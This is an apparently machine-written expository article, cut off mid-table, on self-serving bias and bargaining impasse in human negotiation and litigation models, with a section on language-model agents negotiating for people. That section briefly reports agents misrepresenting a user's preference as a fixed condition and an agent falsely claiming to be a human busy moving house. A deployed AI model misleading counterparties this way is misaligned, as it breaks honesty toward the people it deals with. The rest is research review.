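# Self-serving biases and bargaining impasse in AI agents negotiating for principals

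## Bargaining impasse, self-serving bias and agents that act for others

Self-serving bias in bargaining is the tendency of people in a dispute to judge the same facts in favour of their own side. Psychologists and economists have studied it since the 1970s, largely because it might explain why negotiations fail when both parties would have gained from a deal. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have begun to negotiate for people, and it is not obvious whether the models share the bias.

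*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) shows the bias in people negotiating a wage dispute at a small steel fabrication firm. In the study, 42 business students worked in 21 pairs, with one student in each pair playing the union and the other playing management. Everybody read the same five pages. Before bargaining, each student wrote down the wage they thought a neutral third party would consider fair. The other side never saw this number, and it did not affect the student's course grade, which depended on the wage they negotiated. Union players put the fair wage at $10.61 on average, and management players put it at $10.46.

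Under the rules of the exercise, each dollar above $10 was worth $4 million to the union and cost management $5 million, so the fifteen-cent gap was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. The average pair went through 7.4 days of strike. By the formula in the case, a seven-day strike cost the union $595,000, about as much as the gap was worth to it, and cost management $1,435,000, nearly twice what the gap was worth to management. Pairs whose views of a fair wage were further apart took longer to settle, though the gap accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the length of strikes.

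### Deals that fail although both sides want one

An impasse is a negotiation that ends without agreement. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $80 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than $100. These limits are their reservation values, and the prices between them form the bargaining range, where both sides prefer a deal to no deal. At $90, each side comes out $10 ahead. At $82, the buyer gains $18 and the seller only $2, but the seller still does better than by keeping the bicycle. An impasse here is inefficient because it loses $20 of benefit that the two could have shared. If the buyer's maximum were $70, there would be no bargaining range and both would be right to walk away, so the number of failed negotiations can overstate the number of mistakes.

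Economists usually explain the failure of two people with a $20 range to trade by private information, meaning facts that only one side knows. The seller doesn't know that the buyer would pay up to $100, and the buyer doesn't know that the seller would accept $80. As Babcock and Loewenstein (2000) describe the theory in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, each side uses costly delay to signal its limit. A seller who holds out for a week is more believable than one who merely claims to be at the limit. They also consider the theory hard to test, since good measures of bargainers' uncertainty are rare.

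Self-serving bias offers a different explanation, which holds even if both sides know both numbers. Thompson and Loewenstein argue from the observation that people dislike settling for what they consider unfair and will give up money to avoid it. If the seller thinks $95 is the fair price and the buyer thinks $85 is, the seller might refuse anything under $92 and the buyer anything over $88. No acceptable price then remains, although the range of prices that would leave both better off financially is as wide as before. How far apart the two views must be to prevent a deal depends on the cost of continuing the dispute, which is a matter for formal models. That cost can be large. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) cites research by James Kakalik and colleagues on asbestos lawsuits, in which plaintiffs received only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent.

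### Fairness, predictions and credit

Researchers use "self-serving bias" to refer to at least three different judgments, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The steel dispute concerns judgments of fairness. An older questionnaire by Messick and Sentis (1979), which Thompson and Loewenstein describe, shows how such judgments can shift. It asked people to imagine that one worker had received $25 for seven hours on a task, and to say how much another should get for ten hours. The average answer was $35.24 when people imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker and $30.29 when they imagined somebody else. Equal hourly pay would give that worker $35.71 and equal pay per person would give $25, so the first answer almost matches equal hourly pay and the second is about halfway between the two principles. Both principles are reasonable, so people can lean towards the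 one that suits them.

Predictions of a neutral ruling, however, can turn out to be wrong. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, define the bias in lawsuits as plaintiffs having systematically higher expectations of what a trial is worth than defendants. Any two people will guess differently about a judge's ruling, and if the plaintiff's guess is lower as often as it is higher, the differences are noise. The relevant measure is therefore the role gap, which is the average difference between the two sides' private judgments of the same case.

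Self-serving bias also affects attribution, the judgment of who or what caused an outcome and so who deserves credit or blame. Ross and Sicoly (1979) found that when husbands and wives each estimate their own share of the housework, the two shares usually add up to more than 100%. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* treats this overestimate of one's own contribution as a separate source of disagreement from optimism about winning in court. But it does affect judgments of fairness, because people who think rewards should follow contributions and overrate their own contributions will also overrate what they are owed.

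However, inflated credit alone is not quite enough to show a self-serving bias. Ross and Sicoly's couples also claimed too much responsibility for bad things, such as starting arguments, which a wish to flatter themselves would not explain. Perhaps people just remember their own actions better than other people's. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) uses a more telling measure for pairs of players who share good and bad outcomes. It subtracts the blame a player takes after a failure from the credit the player takes after a success, so a player who claims 60% in both cases scores zero.

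All of these comparisons depend on holding the information fixed while the role changes, which is easy to get wrong. In the experiments in *Audit Without Verification* (2026), chains of language-model agents, divided among companies, traced where a fault had entered their material. With three companies, GPT agents placed the fault correctly 44.3% of the time when it came from another company and 13.4% of the time when it came from their own. Position in the chain explains this gap, which could be mistaken for a cover-up. Agents in the company at fault tended to sit closest to the point where the fault entered, so they saw it arrive in their incoming material and blamed somebody upstream. With a single company, and so nobody to protect, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7% depending on position, and once position was fixed, the company made no difference.

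### What a negotiator believes, claims and wants

Each of the three biases is a shift in what someone believes, which makes it different from self-interest and from advocacy. A seller who wants $100 for the bicycle but knows that a neutral person would call $90 fair is self-interested but not biased. A seller who claims that $100 is the only fair price while privately thinking otherwise is engaging in advocacy, which means arguing for a side on purpose, whatever one believes. A biased seller sincerely misjudges the fair price and will give the wrong answer even with nothing to lose by being honest.

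Older experiments often blurred these distinctions. In one by Van Avermaet (1974), people did some paid work and then received $7 in change, with instructions to keep their share and post the rest to another worker. Those who had worked longer and produced more than the other person kept $4.68. Those who had worked less time and produced less kept $3.33, close to an even split. People seem to favor rewarding effort when they have done more and splitting equally when they have done less. But as Thompson and Loewenstein point out, nobody had asked them to take a *fair* share, and some may simply have wanted the money.

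Roth and Murnighan (1982) had pairs divide 100 lottery tickets when one player stood to win $20 and the other $5. The $20 player argued for 50 tickets each, while the $5 player argued for keeping 80, which would make their expected winnings equal. Thompson and Loewenstein interpreted this as a difference in what the players perceived as fair. They may be right, but a $5 player who privately thought 65 tickets was about fair would also have had reason to argue for 80 as a bargaining tactic.

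To learn what negotiators believe, researchers can ask them in private, when they gain nothing by exaggerating. Thompson and Loewenstein did this by asking for a fair wage that was kept hidden and not graded. Babcock and colleagues also rewarded students, in money or marks, for guessing close to the judge's actual award in a lawsuit over a road accident, so students who inflated their guess to help their side would have put that reward at risk. Fairness judgments can't be rewarded this way because they have no correct answer, so predictions give cleaner evidence of belief.

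Two negotiators can also disagree about fairness without either being biased. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, consider companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them. In one of their games the two players can coordinate on an arrangement that pays them 4 and 1, or on one that pays 2 and 2, and if they fail to coordinate both get nothing. A system that maximises the total will hold out for the first, and a system that looks after the worse-off player will hold out for the second. They may deadlock. But each system would apply the same principle from the other player's seat, whereas a self-serving judgment moves with the seat. (A company might of course have picked its principle because it was convenient, in which case the bias lies with the people who chose it.)

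### When a language model does the negotiating

An agent negotiates on behalf of a principal, who may be a person or an organisation. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) summarises the American restatement of agency law as requiring an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within its authority, keep confidences, and deal candidly and diligently. Because agents owe loyalty and candour, the difference between advocacy and bias matters in practice. A lawyer who tells the other side that a case is worth $90,000 may be doing the job well. But if the lawyer believes that figure when the evidence supports $60,000, the client will get bad advice and may turn down a good offer.

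Language models already negotiate for people, at least on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude, its language model, buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. Claude interviewed each person beforehand, and the agents then bargained with one another without consulting anyone. They struck 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

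When a person bargains over their own debt, a self-serving bias favors that person, but a model's bias could favor at least three parties. The first is the user, such as someone selling a bicycle. The second is the developer that trained the model, whose interests can conflict with the user's, for instance if a company's own model were to negotiate a refund from that company for a customer. The third is the model itself. One participant in Project Deal told her agent to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Another agent, negotiating a day out with an employee's dog, said it had replied slowly because it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a human online, which suggests that agents don't always keep to the role in their instructions.

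The agent keeps nothing for itself in any of these cases. Even the ping-pong balls were a purchase the user had ordered. In the experiments in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a party likewise consists of a user and an agent, and the payout is calculated from the user's preferences. The agents still sometimes act as a partisan would, telling the other side that something the user would merely like is a fixed condition. Such a claim to an opponent shows advocacy, but it leaves open what the same model would answer if asked privately for its best estimate of a fair price. A model's "belief" here need only mean that kind of private answer, whether or not models have beliefs in some deeper sense.

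There are decent reasons to expect models to share the human bias. They learned from a great deal of human writing, and *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) gives this as a reason to expect biased outcomes and to have every agent play both sides. That writing presumably includes many people explaining why they are in the right. Developers also train models to take on a role when told to, and a role can affect reasoning as well as tone. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reported that models of that time scored 33% lower on reasoning tasks, on average, when told to answer as a physically disabled person than when told to answer as an able-bodied one. If an irrelevant persona could lower scores that much, telling a model that it represents the seller might well affect its judgment about the price.

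A model, however, has no savings to protect and no obvious motive to deceive itself. How much this matters depends on the source of the human bias. A model may well escape a bias that comes from wanting to win or to feel deserving, but a bias that comes from how people handle information requires no motive. In the journal version of their review, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. In a second experiment by Thompson and Loewenstein, on teachers' pay, negotiators instead recalled more facts favouring their own side than the other (4.18 against 3.52), but did not rate those facts as more important. Thompson and Loewenstein did not rule out motives either. A model with the whole file in front of it has less need to rely on memory, so it may avoid the bias in recall, but it could still give too much weight to the facts on its own side.

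Early evidence is mixed on whether models favour their own side. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) had models divide resources while playing one of the recipients, and varied which recipient they played. Some answers favoured the model's own role, while others sacrificed that role's interests. Such sacrifice would also be a bias, and it would harm a principal who expected the agent to represent them.

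The first question is whether a model's private judgment of a case shifts towards the side it represents when the information is held fixed. The second is whether that shift causes impasses that would not otherwise have happened. The second question needs its own evidence because models can fail to close deals for many other reasons. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents in supply-chain bargaining with a theoretical benchmark in which rational parties agree within two rounds whenever both can gain. Falling short of that benchmark would show that deals were lost, but the cause might be poor arithmetic or excessive caution about a hidden reservation value. To attribute the failures to bias, an experimenter would have to vary the size of the role gap and see whether the number of failed deals changes with it.

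## Models of why bargaining fails when both sides could gain

How large a role gap must be to prevent a deal depends on what the two sides lose by not agreeing. Lawsuits are a convenient case for working this out, because without a deal both sides have to pay for a trial.

### How optimism closes the bargaining range

Suppose a plaintiff expects a court to award her x_P, and a trial would cost her c_P. She expects to come away from the trial with x_P − c_P, so she won't settle for less. The defendant expects an award of x_D and costs of c_D, so he won't pay more than x_D + c_D to settle. They have a deal to make only if her minimum is no higher than his maximum:

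x_P − c_P ≤ x_D + c_D

Moving the expectations to one side and the costs to the other gives:

x_P − x_D ≤ c_P + c_D

The two sides can settle only if the gap between their expectations of the trial is no larger than its combined cost. Gallice (2011), in *Self-serving biased reference points*, derives the same condition and credits it to Steven Shavell (1982). The condition assumes that each side pays its own costs and cares only about money.

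Suppose the plaintiff expects to win $50,000 at trial, the defendant expects to lose $25,000, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. She would accept no less than $40,000 and he would pay no more than $35,000, so there is no bargaining range. If both expected $37,500, she would accept anything above $27,500 and he would pay anything up to $47,500. That range is $20,000 wide, which is the amount they would save together by avoiding a trial. Each dollar by which her expectation exceeds his narrows the range by a dollar. A $15,000 gap would still leave a $5,000 range, so a bias does not always prevent a settlement.

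If $37,500 is the correct expectation and the pair go to trial because they disagree, the plaintiff will net $27,500 on average and the defendant will pay $47,500. Any settlement between those amounts would have been better for both.

A larger amount at stake can also make settlement harder. If one side puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 60% and the other puts it at 40%, they are $10,000 apart on a $50,000 claim and $100,000 apart on a $500,000 claim, and legal costs may not grow as fast. *Asymmetric information, self-serving bias and the pretrial negotiation impasse* (Langlais, 2008) presents a model in which trials become more common as the expected award rises. Trials are also more common in the model when the loser must pay the winner's costs, since that rule raises the stakes.

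Even without bias, random error can open a gap between the two sides' estimates. George Priest and Benjamin Klein built a model on such errors in 1984, and *Playing against an Apparent Opponent* (Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov, 2012) contrasts it with models of bias. Suppose each side's estimate is equally likely to be $12,500 too high or $12,500 too low, independently of the other's. One time in four, the plaintiff's estimate will be too high and the defendant's too low, and they will go to court even though the role gap averages zero.

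### How private information prevents deals

The main rival explanation does not require either side to hold mistaken beliefs. Suppose the defendant knows whether a damaging email exists, and any such email would come out at trial. The court would award $60,000 with the email and $15,000 without it. The plaintiff knows only that the two cases are equally likely, so she correctly expects an average award of $37,500. A trial again costs each side $10,000, and the plaintiff can make one final demand.

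If the plaintiff asks for $25,000, the defendant will pay whether or not there is an email. If she asks for $70,000, a defendant with the email will be barely willing to pay, while a defendant without it will refuse, and she will net $5,000 at trial. The higher demand brings her $37,500 on average, so she makes it. Half the time they end up in court, although any settlement between $5,000 and $25,000 would have left both better off. The defendant could tell her that there is no email, but she can't rely on this because he would say the same if there were one.

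Changing the bargaining procedure, for example by allowing more than one demand, does not in general prevent bargaining from failing. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object. They proved that if both must join voluntarily and neither has a reason to misstate their valuation, no procedure will complete every trade worth making unless an outsider subsidises it.

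The bicycle from the previous section shows why the subsidy is needed. Suppose others know only that each side's reservation value is between $0 and $100. A buyer whose true limit is $88 will claim a lower one if that lowers the price. To remove this incentive, the price the buyer pays must not depend on the buyer's own claim. For every worthwhile trade to go ahead, that price must be the seller's limit, say $80. By the same reasoning, the seller must receive the buyer's limit of $88, so somebody else would have to supply the $8 difference.

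The theorem applies only when the gains from trade are uncertain, as Figueroa (2026) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*. If everyone knew that the seller would take $80 and the buyer would pay $100, a fixed price of $90 would work every time. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the result also depends on how people value money, and that sufficiently risk-averse parties can trade efficiently. The losses may also be moderate. McAfee (2007) finds in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that they are at most half of the possible gains when the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value.

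The lawsuit over the email falls outside the theorem because avoiding a trial always saves $20,000. But a fixed price fails there too, because a defendant without the email will pay at most $25,000, and a plaintiff who doesn't know about the email can expect to net $27,500 at trial.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Researchers can test for self-serving bias by privately asking both sides what they expect, but they have to ask everyone before the bargaining, including those who later settle. Across all cases in the email example, the plaintiff and the defendant both expect $37,500 on average. Among the cases that reach court, however, the plaintiff expects $37,500 and the defendant expects $15,000. A researcher who questioned only those pairs would find a $22,500 gap even though both groups are perfectly rational.

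Excessive optimism can sometimes be detected from one side's estimates alone. In final-offer arbitration, each party submits a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of the two, so the parties' chances of winning must average 50%. *Pretrial negotiations under optimism* cites an experiment by Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman (1983) in which negotiators put their own chances at 68% on average. Private information can justify one negotiator's confidence, but it should make the opponent less confident, so it should not raise the average.

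Experimenters can also remove the private information. If both sides read the same file and still expect different awards depending on their role, hidden facts about the case can't be the reason. The laboratory experiments with human bargainers rely on this. Experimenters can instead change people's confidence and test whether fewer pairs reach a deal. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* did this with a general knowledge quiz whose results determined how much money each pair had to divide. An easy quiz made people overrate their standing, and 15% of those pairs failed to agree, compared with 4% after a hard quiz. All the failures after the easy quiz came from pairs with the smaller sum to divide.

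Court records are harder to interpret. In the email example, only defendants with good cases go to trial, so plaintiffs should do badly at trial. The prediction would reverse if the plaintiff held the secret, and there might be no prediction if both sides held secrets, as *Private Information, Self-Serving Biases, and Optimal Settlement Mechanisms* (Seabury and Talley, 2003) points out. The evidence on win rates is also mixed. Langlais lists some studies that put plaintiffs' success at trial near 50%, as simple models of optimism predict, and others that put it below 20%.

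Seabury and Talley looked instead at how win rates changed after a 1975 California law limited medical malpractice damages for losses such as pain and suffering. They compared malpractice trials in San Francisco with other trials there and with trials in Cook County, Illinois. The change in win rates fitted their model of optimism better than their model of private information, though they called the results preliminary.

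Both explanations can also apply to the same dispute. In Langlais's model, the private information is the plaintiff's bias. The defendant makes one offer without knowing how optimistic the plaintiff is. Less optimistic plaintiffs accept it, and more optimistic ones go to court. Letting both sides read every document would not prevent this, because the defendant still wouldn't know how the plaintiff interprets them.

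### When the two sides disagree about fairness

The optimism condition concerns the parties' predictions of a judge's ruling, but much bargaining has no judge. Kohnz (2006), in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, models disagreement about fairness instead. She uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of some money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, each player receives an outside option, which both know in advance.

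Suppose a proposer and a responder have $100 to divide, and if they fail to agree, the responder gets $40 and the proposer gets nothing. One reasonable standard of fairness is an equal split, which gives the responder $50. Another is to give the responder his $40 and split the remaining $60 equally, which gives him $70. If the proposer considers the equal split fair and the responder considers $70 fair, each has a self-serving bias in Kohnz's sense, because each considers fair the standard that gives them more.

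People in her model care about money, but they also dislike ending up further behind the other person, or less far ahead, than they think is fair. (They may also dislike being too far ahead, but this example ignores that.) In this example, each dollar short of the fair outcome bothers them as much as losing a dollar. The responder thinks he should finish $40 ahead. An offer of $60 puts him only $20 ahead, which is $20 short, so the offer is worth $40 to him, the same as his outside option. He will refuse anything lower than $60.

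The proposer thinks both sides should end up with the same amount. If she gives up $80, she keeps $20 and ends up $60 behind, which is worth −$40 to her. If the talks fail, she gets nothing and is $40 behind, which is also worth −$40. So she would give up at most $80. If both sides cared only about money, the bargaining range would be $40 to $100. Their two standards of fairness narrow it to between $60 and $80, so a deal is still possible.

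Whether they reach a deal depends on whether the proposer understands that the responder applies a different standard. A proposer who does, whom Kohnz calls sophisticated, will offer $60, and he will accept. A naive proposer believes that her own standard is impartial and that the responder shares it. She calculates that he would accept about $47 and offers that, but he rejects it and she gets nothing. When proposers are also unsure how strongly responders feel about unfairness, even sophisticated ones sometimes offer too little, but naive ones fail at least as often.

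Babcock and Loewenstein suggested that biased views of fairness could eliminate the bargaining range, but Kohnz proves that in her model they never do so as long as there is money to gain from a deal. Her result depends heavily on the assumption that unfairness hurts just as much when the talks fail, so a proposer who walks away still minds the responder's lead. A seller who would resent letting a bicycle go too cheaply might not resent keeping it, and then the range could vanish. Kohnz acknowledges this possibility, and Babcock and Loewenstein's argument probably holds for at least some disputes.

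Gallice reaches a similar result for lawsuits by assuming that litigants dislike getting less than they expected from a trial. This dislike does not make settlement any harder than the optimism condition already implies, because whenever there is a bargaining range, a settlement in the middle of it gives both sides more than they expected to get in court.

Kohnz's evidence is suggestive. She cites an experiment by Marc Knez and Colin Camerer in which players had unequal outside options and responders rejected 45% to 48% of offers, compared with around 20% in ordinary ultimatum games. Naive proposers would produce such a rise, but there are other possible explanations. In another experiment, by Armin Falk and colleagues, 24% of responders rejected an offer of 12 out of 20 when their outside option was 10. Falk and colleagues attributed this to spite. Kohnz suggests that these responders thought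 15 was fair, but she leaves the question open.

Her model implies a different remedy from the optimism condition. A proposer who learns the responder's standard can offer $60 without agreeing with that standard, and some proposed remedies for negotiating agents similarly adapt to the other side's fairness norm. This kind of knowledge helps much less when litigants disagree about a trial. A defendant may know that the plaintiff expects $50,000 and still refuse to pay more than $35,000 because he thinks she is wrong.

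### When bias pays

Bias can also help a negotiator get better terms, because it commits her to a tough position. Any plaintiff can threaten to go to trial, but one who sincerely expects to win $50,000 will carry out the threat if the offer is too low. A defendant who knows this has to offer more.

Gallice assumes, following work by Oren Bar-Gill, that parties with a bargaining range settle halfway between their limits. Applying that rule to the earlier lawsuit, in which $37,500 is the correct expectation and a trial costs each side $10,000, gives these outcomes:

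| | Defendant expects $37,500 | Defendant expects $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Plaintiff expects $37,500** | Settle at $37,500 | Settle at $31,250 |
| **Plaintiff expects $50,000** | Settle at $43,750 | Trial: she nets $27,500, he pays $47,500 |

The plaintiff's bias earns her $6,250 if the defendant is accurate, but costs her $3,750 if the defendant is also biased, because she goes to trial instead of settling for $31,250. A smaller bias is safer, since the two sides could still barely settle, at $37,500, if each were off by $10,000.

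Bar-Gill asked what level of optimism would survive if successful types of litigant became more common over time. According to Langlais, optimism wins litigants better terms but also makes some settlements fail, so the population ends up with "cautious optimism". Kohnz reports a similar result from Aviad Heifetz and Ella Segev, in whose model moderate toughness evolves.

The effect of bias is less clear when one side has private information. *Pretrial Bargaining with Self-Serving Bias and Asymmetric Information* (Farmer and Pecorino, 2001) models a lawsuit in which both parties have a self-serving bias but only the defendant knows how likely he is to lose. According to Langlais, more bias in the plaintiff leads to more trials, while more bias in the defendant can raise or lower the number. Landeo and colleagues object that the defendant in this model is biased about something he knows, whereas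 the experiments find bias where the facts are ambiguous.

Landeo and colleagues model the bias as an error in predicting how much the court will add to the plaintiff's financial losses for harms such as pain and suffering. Neither side knows this amount. The plaintiff overestimates it, the defendant underestimates it, and each assumes that the other shares their view. The plaintiff, who knows her financial losses, makes a single demand equal to what she thinks a trial would cost the defendant. He refuses larger demands more often, because otherwise every plaintiff would exaggerate her losses.

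Both biases lead to more trials, but once an accident has happened, the defendant's bias raises his own payoff, while the plaintiff's bias lowers hers. Suppose her losses are $20,000, the smallest possible loss is $10,000, the court always awards double the plaintiff's losses, and a trial costs each side $10,000. With accurate beliefs, she demands $50,000. In the model, an unbiased defendant refuses this demand 63% of the time, and her average payoff is about $37,400. If she expects the court to award two and a half times her losses, she demands $60,000, he refuses 78% of the time, and her average payoff falls to about $36,700. Her original demand already equaled the award plus his trial costs, so asking for more mostly adds trials.

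The defendant gains because his bias makes him more likely to refuse such inflated demands. If the plaintiff were unbiased, her demand would equal his true cost of going to trial, and refusing it more often would save him nothing. But his bias also makes him underestimate what an accident would cost him, so he spends too little on preventing one. Overall, the bias may raise or lower his payoff.

### Choosing a representative

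Although most people can't choose their own beliefs, a principal can choose a representative who holds different ones. A plaintiff who knows her case is worth $37,500 could hire a lawyer who sincerely thinks it is worth $50,000 and let that lawyer decide when to settle. By the figures in the table, she gains from this if the chance that the defendant has hired an equally partisan lawyer is below 62.5%. The defendant faces the same calculation. If each side hired a partisan lawyer 62.5% of the time, neither could do better by changing that rate, and about 39% of cases would end in an avoidable trial.

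A biased lawyer gives the principal an advantage only if the other side can tell what the lawyer will accept and has time to respond. The principal must also be unable or unwilling to overrule the lawyer, since an opponent who expects her to give in can wait. If she is making a final demand to somebody who doesn't know about the lawyer's bias, as in the model by Landeo and colleagues, an accurate lawyer would serve her better.

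A partisan lawyer will also give the client bad advice. She could avoid this and get the same firmness by ordering an accurate lawyer to accept nothing below $40,000. If the other side were equally firm, she would run the same risk of an unnecessary trial, but she would have a correct view of the odds and could lower the limit if new evidence weakened her case. However, an opponent who knows she can lower the limit has less reason to believe it is final.

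## Laboratory experiments with human bargainers

No money changed hands in Messick and Sentis's pay questionnaire, and participants didn't have to reach an agreement. The $4.95 difference between what they thought was fair for themselves and for someone else therefore doesn't show that they would lose a deal over it.

Babcock and colleagues also cite a study by Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril (1954), in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a bad-tempered football game between their universities and counted the infractions. Students from each university counted fewer infractions by their own team than students from the other university did. But the students had chosen their universities and presumably had friends there, so the two groups differed in more than which team they supported.

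An experimenter testing whether taking a side changes people's judgment and makes them less likely to reach a deal has to assign the sides at random, give both sides the same information and let them bargain for something they want. George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff, Colin Camerer and Linda Babcock did this in the early 1990s with a lawsuit over a road accident. Much of the laboratory evidence on self-serving bias and impasse comes from this one case.

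### The road-accident case

In one experiment, two students play the plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000. The researchers condensed a real Texas lawsuit into 27 pages of testimony, police reports and maps. Both students read the same material, and each knows that the other has read it.

A judge in Texas also read the pages and awarded the plaintiff $30,560. The students knew about the award but didn't learn the amount until the session was over. According to Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, the researchers asked a new judge instead of using the result of the actual lawsuit because students might have suspected them of picking a case with an unusually high or low award.

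Before bargaining, each student privately writes down a fair settlement and a best guess of the judge's award. In the 1995 version of the experiment, a guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus. The researchers paid $1 for every $10,000 in the case, so the bonus was worth as much to a student as an extra $10,000 in the settlement.

The pair then have 30 minutes to talk face to face. Every five minutes, both hand in a sealed offer. If the defendant offers at least as much as the plaintiff asks, they settle at the midpoint. If not, each side pays $5,000 in legal fees and they try again. After six failed rounds, the plaintiff gets the judge's award.

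A pair that never settles pays five of these fees, not six, because failure to settle in the last round leads to the judge's ruling rather than another fee. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) accordingly puts the cost of an impasse at $25,000 for each side. The published averages are also consistent with five fees. In one group of 26 pairs, Babcock and colleagues report average legal costs of $27,308 for the two sides together. A sixth fee for the nine pairs that failed to settle would have raised this to about $30,800.

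An impasse therefore leaves the plaintiff with $5,560, or 56 cents in cash. The defendant, who starts with $10, keeps $4.44. If they had settled for the same $30,560 in the first round, each would have taken home $2.50 more. These sums are small, but Babcock and colleagues say students behave much the same when bargaining for course grades.

### Role gaps and failed negotiations

In the first experiment, published in 1993, plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award averaged $14,527 higher than defendants' guesses, according to a review by McAdams (1998). Plaintiffs' figures for a fair settlement were $17,709 higher than defendants'. Random errors, as in Priest and Klein's model, can't account for these gaps.

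Pairs with larger gaps were also more likely to end in impasse. In later data from Babcock and colleagues, the 39 pairs that settled had an average gap of $6,562 in their predictions of the award, and the 10 that failed to settle had an average gap of $41,800. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the gap, because about half of the 49 pairs had first listed the weaknesses of their own case, which made them both less biased and more likely to settle. Among the 26 pairs that had not done this, the average gap was $21,783 and 35% failed to settle.

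Such a correlation does not show that the bias causes the impasse. A combative student might guess high when playing the plaintiff and also refuse reasonable offers, even if the guess had no influence on the bargaining. Students might also be acting, and could write down an unreasonable number because they think that is how litigants behave. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and rely on the rewards to make students take the bargaining seriously.

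### Learning one's side before or after reading

The experiment in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* addressed this problem by changing when students learned which side they were on. Some pairs learned their sides first, then read the file, wrote down their two numbers and negotiated. Other pairs read the file and wrote down their numbers first, and learned their sides just before negotiating.

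| | Settled | Impasse |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned their side before reading** | 72% | 28% |
| **Learned their side after reading** | 94% | 6% |

McAdams describes the difference as highly significant. Landeo notes that the pairs who knew their sides from the start also took longer to settle. If 6% of these pairs would have failed to settle even without the bias, then knowing their side while reading accounts for nearly four-fifths of the failures in the group that knew from the start.

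The researchers decided when each student learned their side, so combative students were no more likely to learn it early than late. This supports a causal claim about the timing. Both groups had the same file, fees and money at stake, and everybody knew their side before bargaining began. A student who learned late that she was the plaintiff wanted a large settlement just as much as one who had known all along, and had the same reasons to exaggerate and act the part, but she had read the evidence without knowing her side.

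Among the students who learned their sides late, future plaintiffs did not guess higher than future defendants. Only chance could have produced such a gap, because they wrote down their numbers before they had a side. They may well have become biased a few minutes later. The useful evidence is that they settled more often than those who learned their sides earlier, which suggests that any bias they picked up was weaker or did less harm.

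These students had also written down an impartial estimate before they learned their side. According to Autor, the hypothesis behind the experiment was that people find it easier to read information in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made. Some of the benefit might therefore come from writing the number down rather than from reading the file before knowing their side. Separating the two effects would require a third group that read the file before learning its side but wrote down its estimates only afterward.

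Autor also notes that in the 1995 data, the timing no longer seems to affect whether the two students settle once the analysis accounts for how far apart their perceptions were, as one would expect if the timing works by changing perceptions. This is weaker evidence than the difference in settlement rates, because the researchers did not assign the perceptions at random.

### Weighing the arguments

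After bargaining, the students in the 1995 experiment rated, from 0 to 10, how important a judge would consider each of 16 arguments from the case, eight for each side. The students favoured their own side's arguments more strongly if they had known their side while reading. This suggests, as Babcock and Loewenstein argue, that the bias enters when people weigh each piece of evidence.

The bargainers gave their ratings after arguing for up to half an hour, and people may come to believe what they have just argued. Both groups had argued, so this can't easily explain the whole difference between them. But those who learned their side early took longer to settle and so argued for longer, which could explain part of it.

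Complicated facts seem to make the bias worse. In their second strike experiment, Thompson and Loewenstein found that negotiators' views of fairness were more egocentric when they received background information about the dispute, and when a strike would cost the two sides different amounts. Five pages about a steel firm give each side more facts to interpret in its own favor than a single number does. The bias was weaker after the negotiation than before it, so talking to the other side may correct some of it.

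McAdams describes an experiment by Linda Stanley and Don Coursey (1990) in which the colour of a chip drawn from an urn decided the outcome of a "trial". Bargainers could sample some chips beforehand to estimate the odds, and more pairs settled when they could draw larger samples. A red chip means the same thing to the plaintiff and the defendant, so a larger sample brings their estimates together. Testimony that a car was going "pretty fast" may not have that effect, because the two sides can interpret it differently.

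The 1995 researchers suggested that giving both sides more information about a dispute could make settlement less likely. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, since every participant read the same 27 pages.

### When a role gap closes the bargaining range

The optimism condition from the previous section makes a deal depend on how the role gap compares with the costs the bargainers would save by settling. In the accident case, these savings shrink every five minutes.

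Suppose a pair settle in round n. Each side will already have paid 5,000(n − 1) in fees. If they never settle, each will pay 25,000. The joint saving from settling in round n is therefore:

2 × [25,000 − 5,000(n − 1)] = 50,000 − 10,000(n − 1)

The remaining saving is $50,000 in the first round and nothing in the sixth. If both sides care only about money, a role gap larger than this saving eliminates the bargaining range.

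Take a plaintiff who expects the judge to award $38,000 and a defendant who expects $23,000. Their gap of $15,000 is close to the average in the 1993 study (in which the legal costs varied, so the fees here are those of the later experiments). In the first round, she can avoid $25,000 in fees by settling, so she would accept anything above $13,000. He would pay anything up to $48,000. Each failed round uses up $5,000 of each side's savings, which raises her minimum and lowers his maximum:

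| Round | Joint saving | She accepts at least | He pays at most | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $13,000 | $48,000 | $35,000 |
| 2 | $40,000 | $18,000 | $43,000 | $25,000 |
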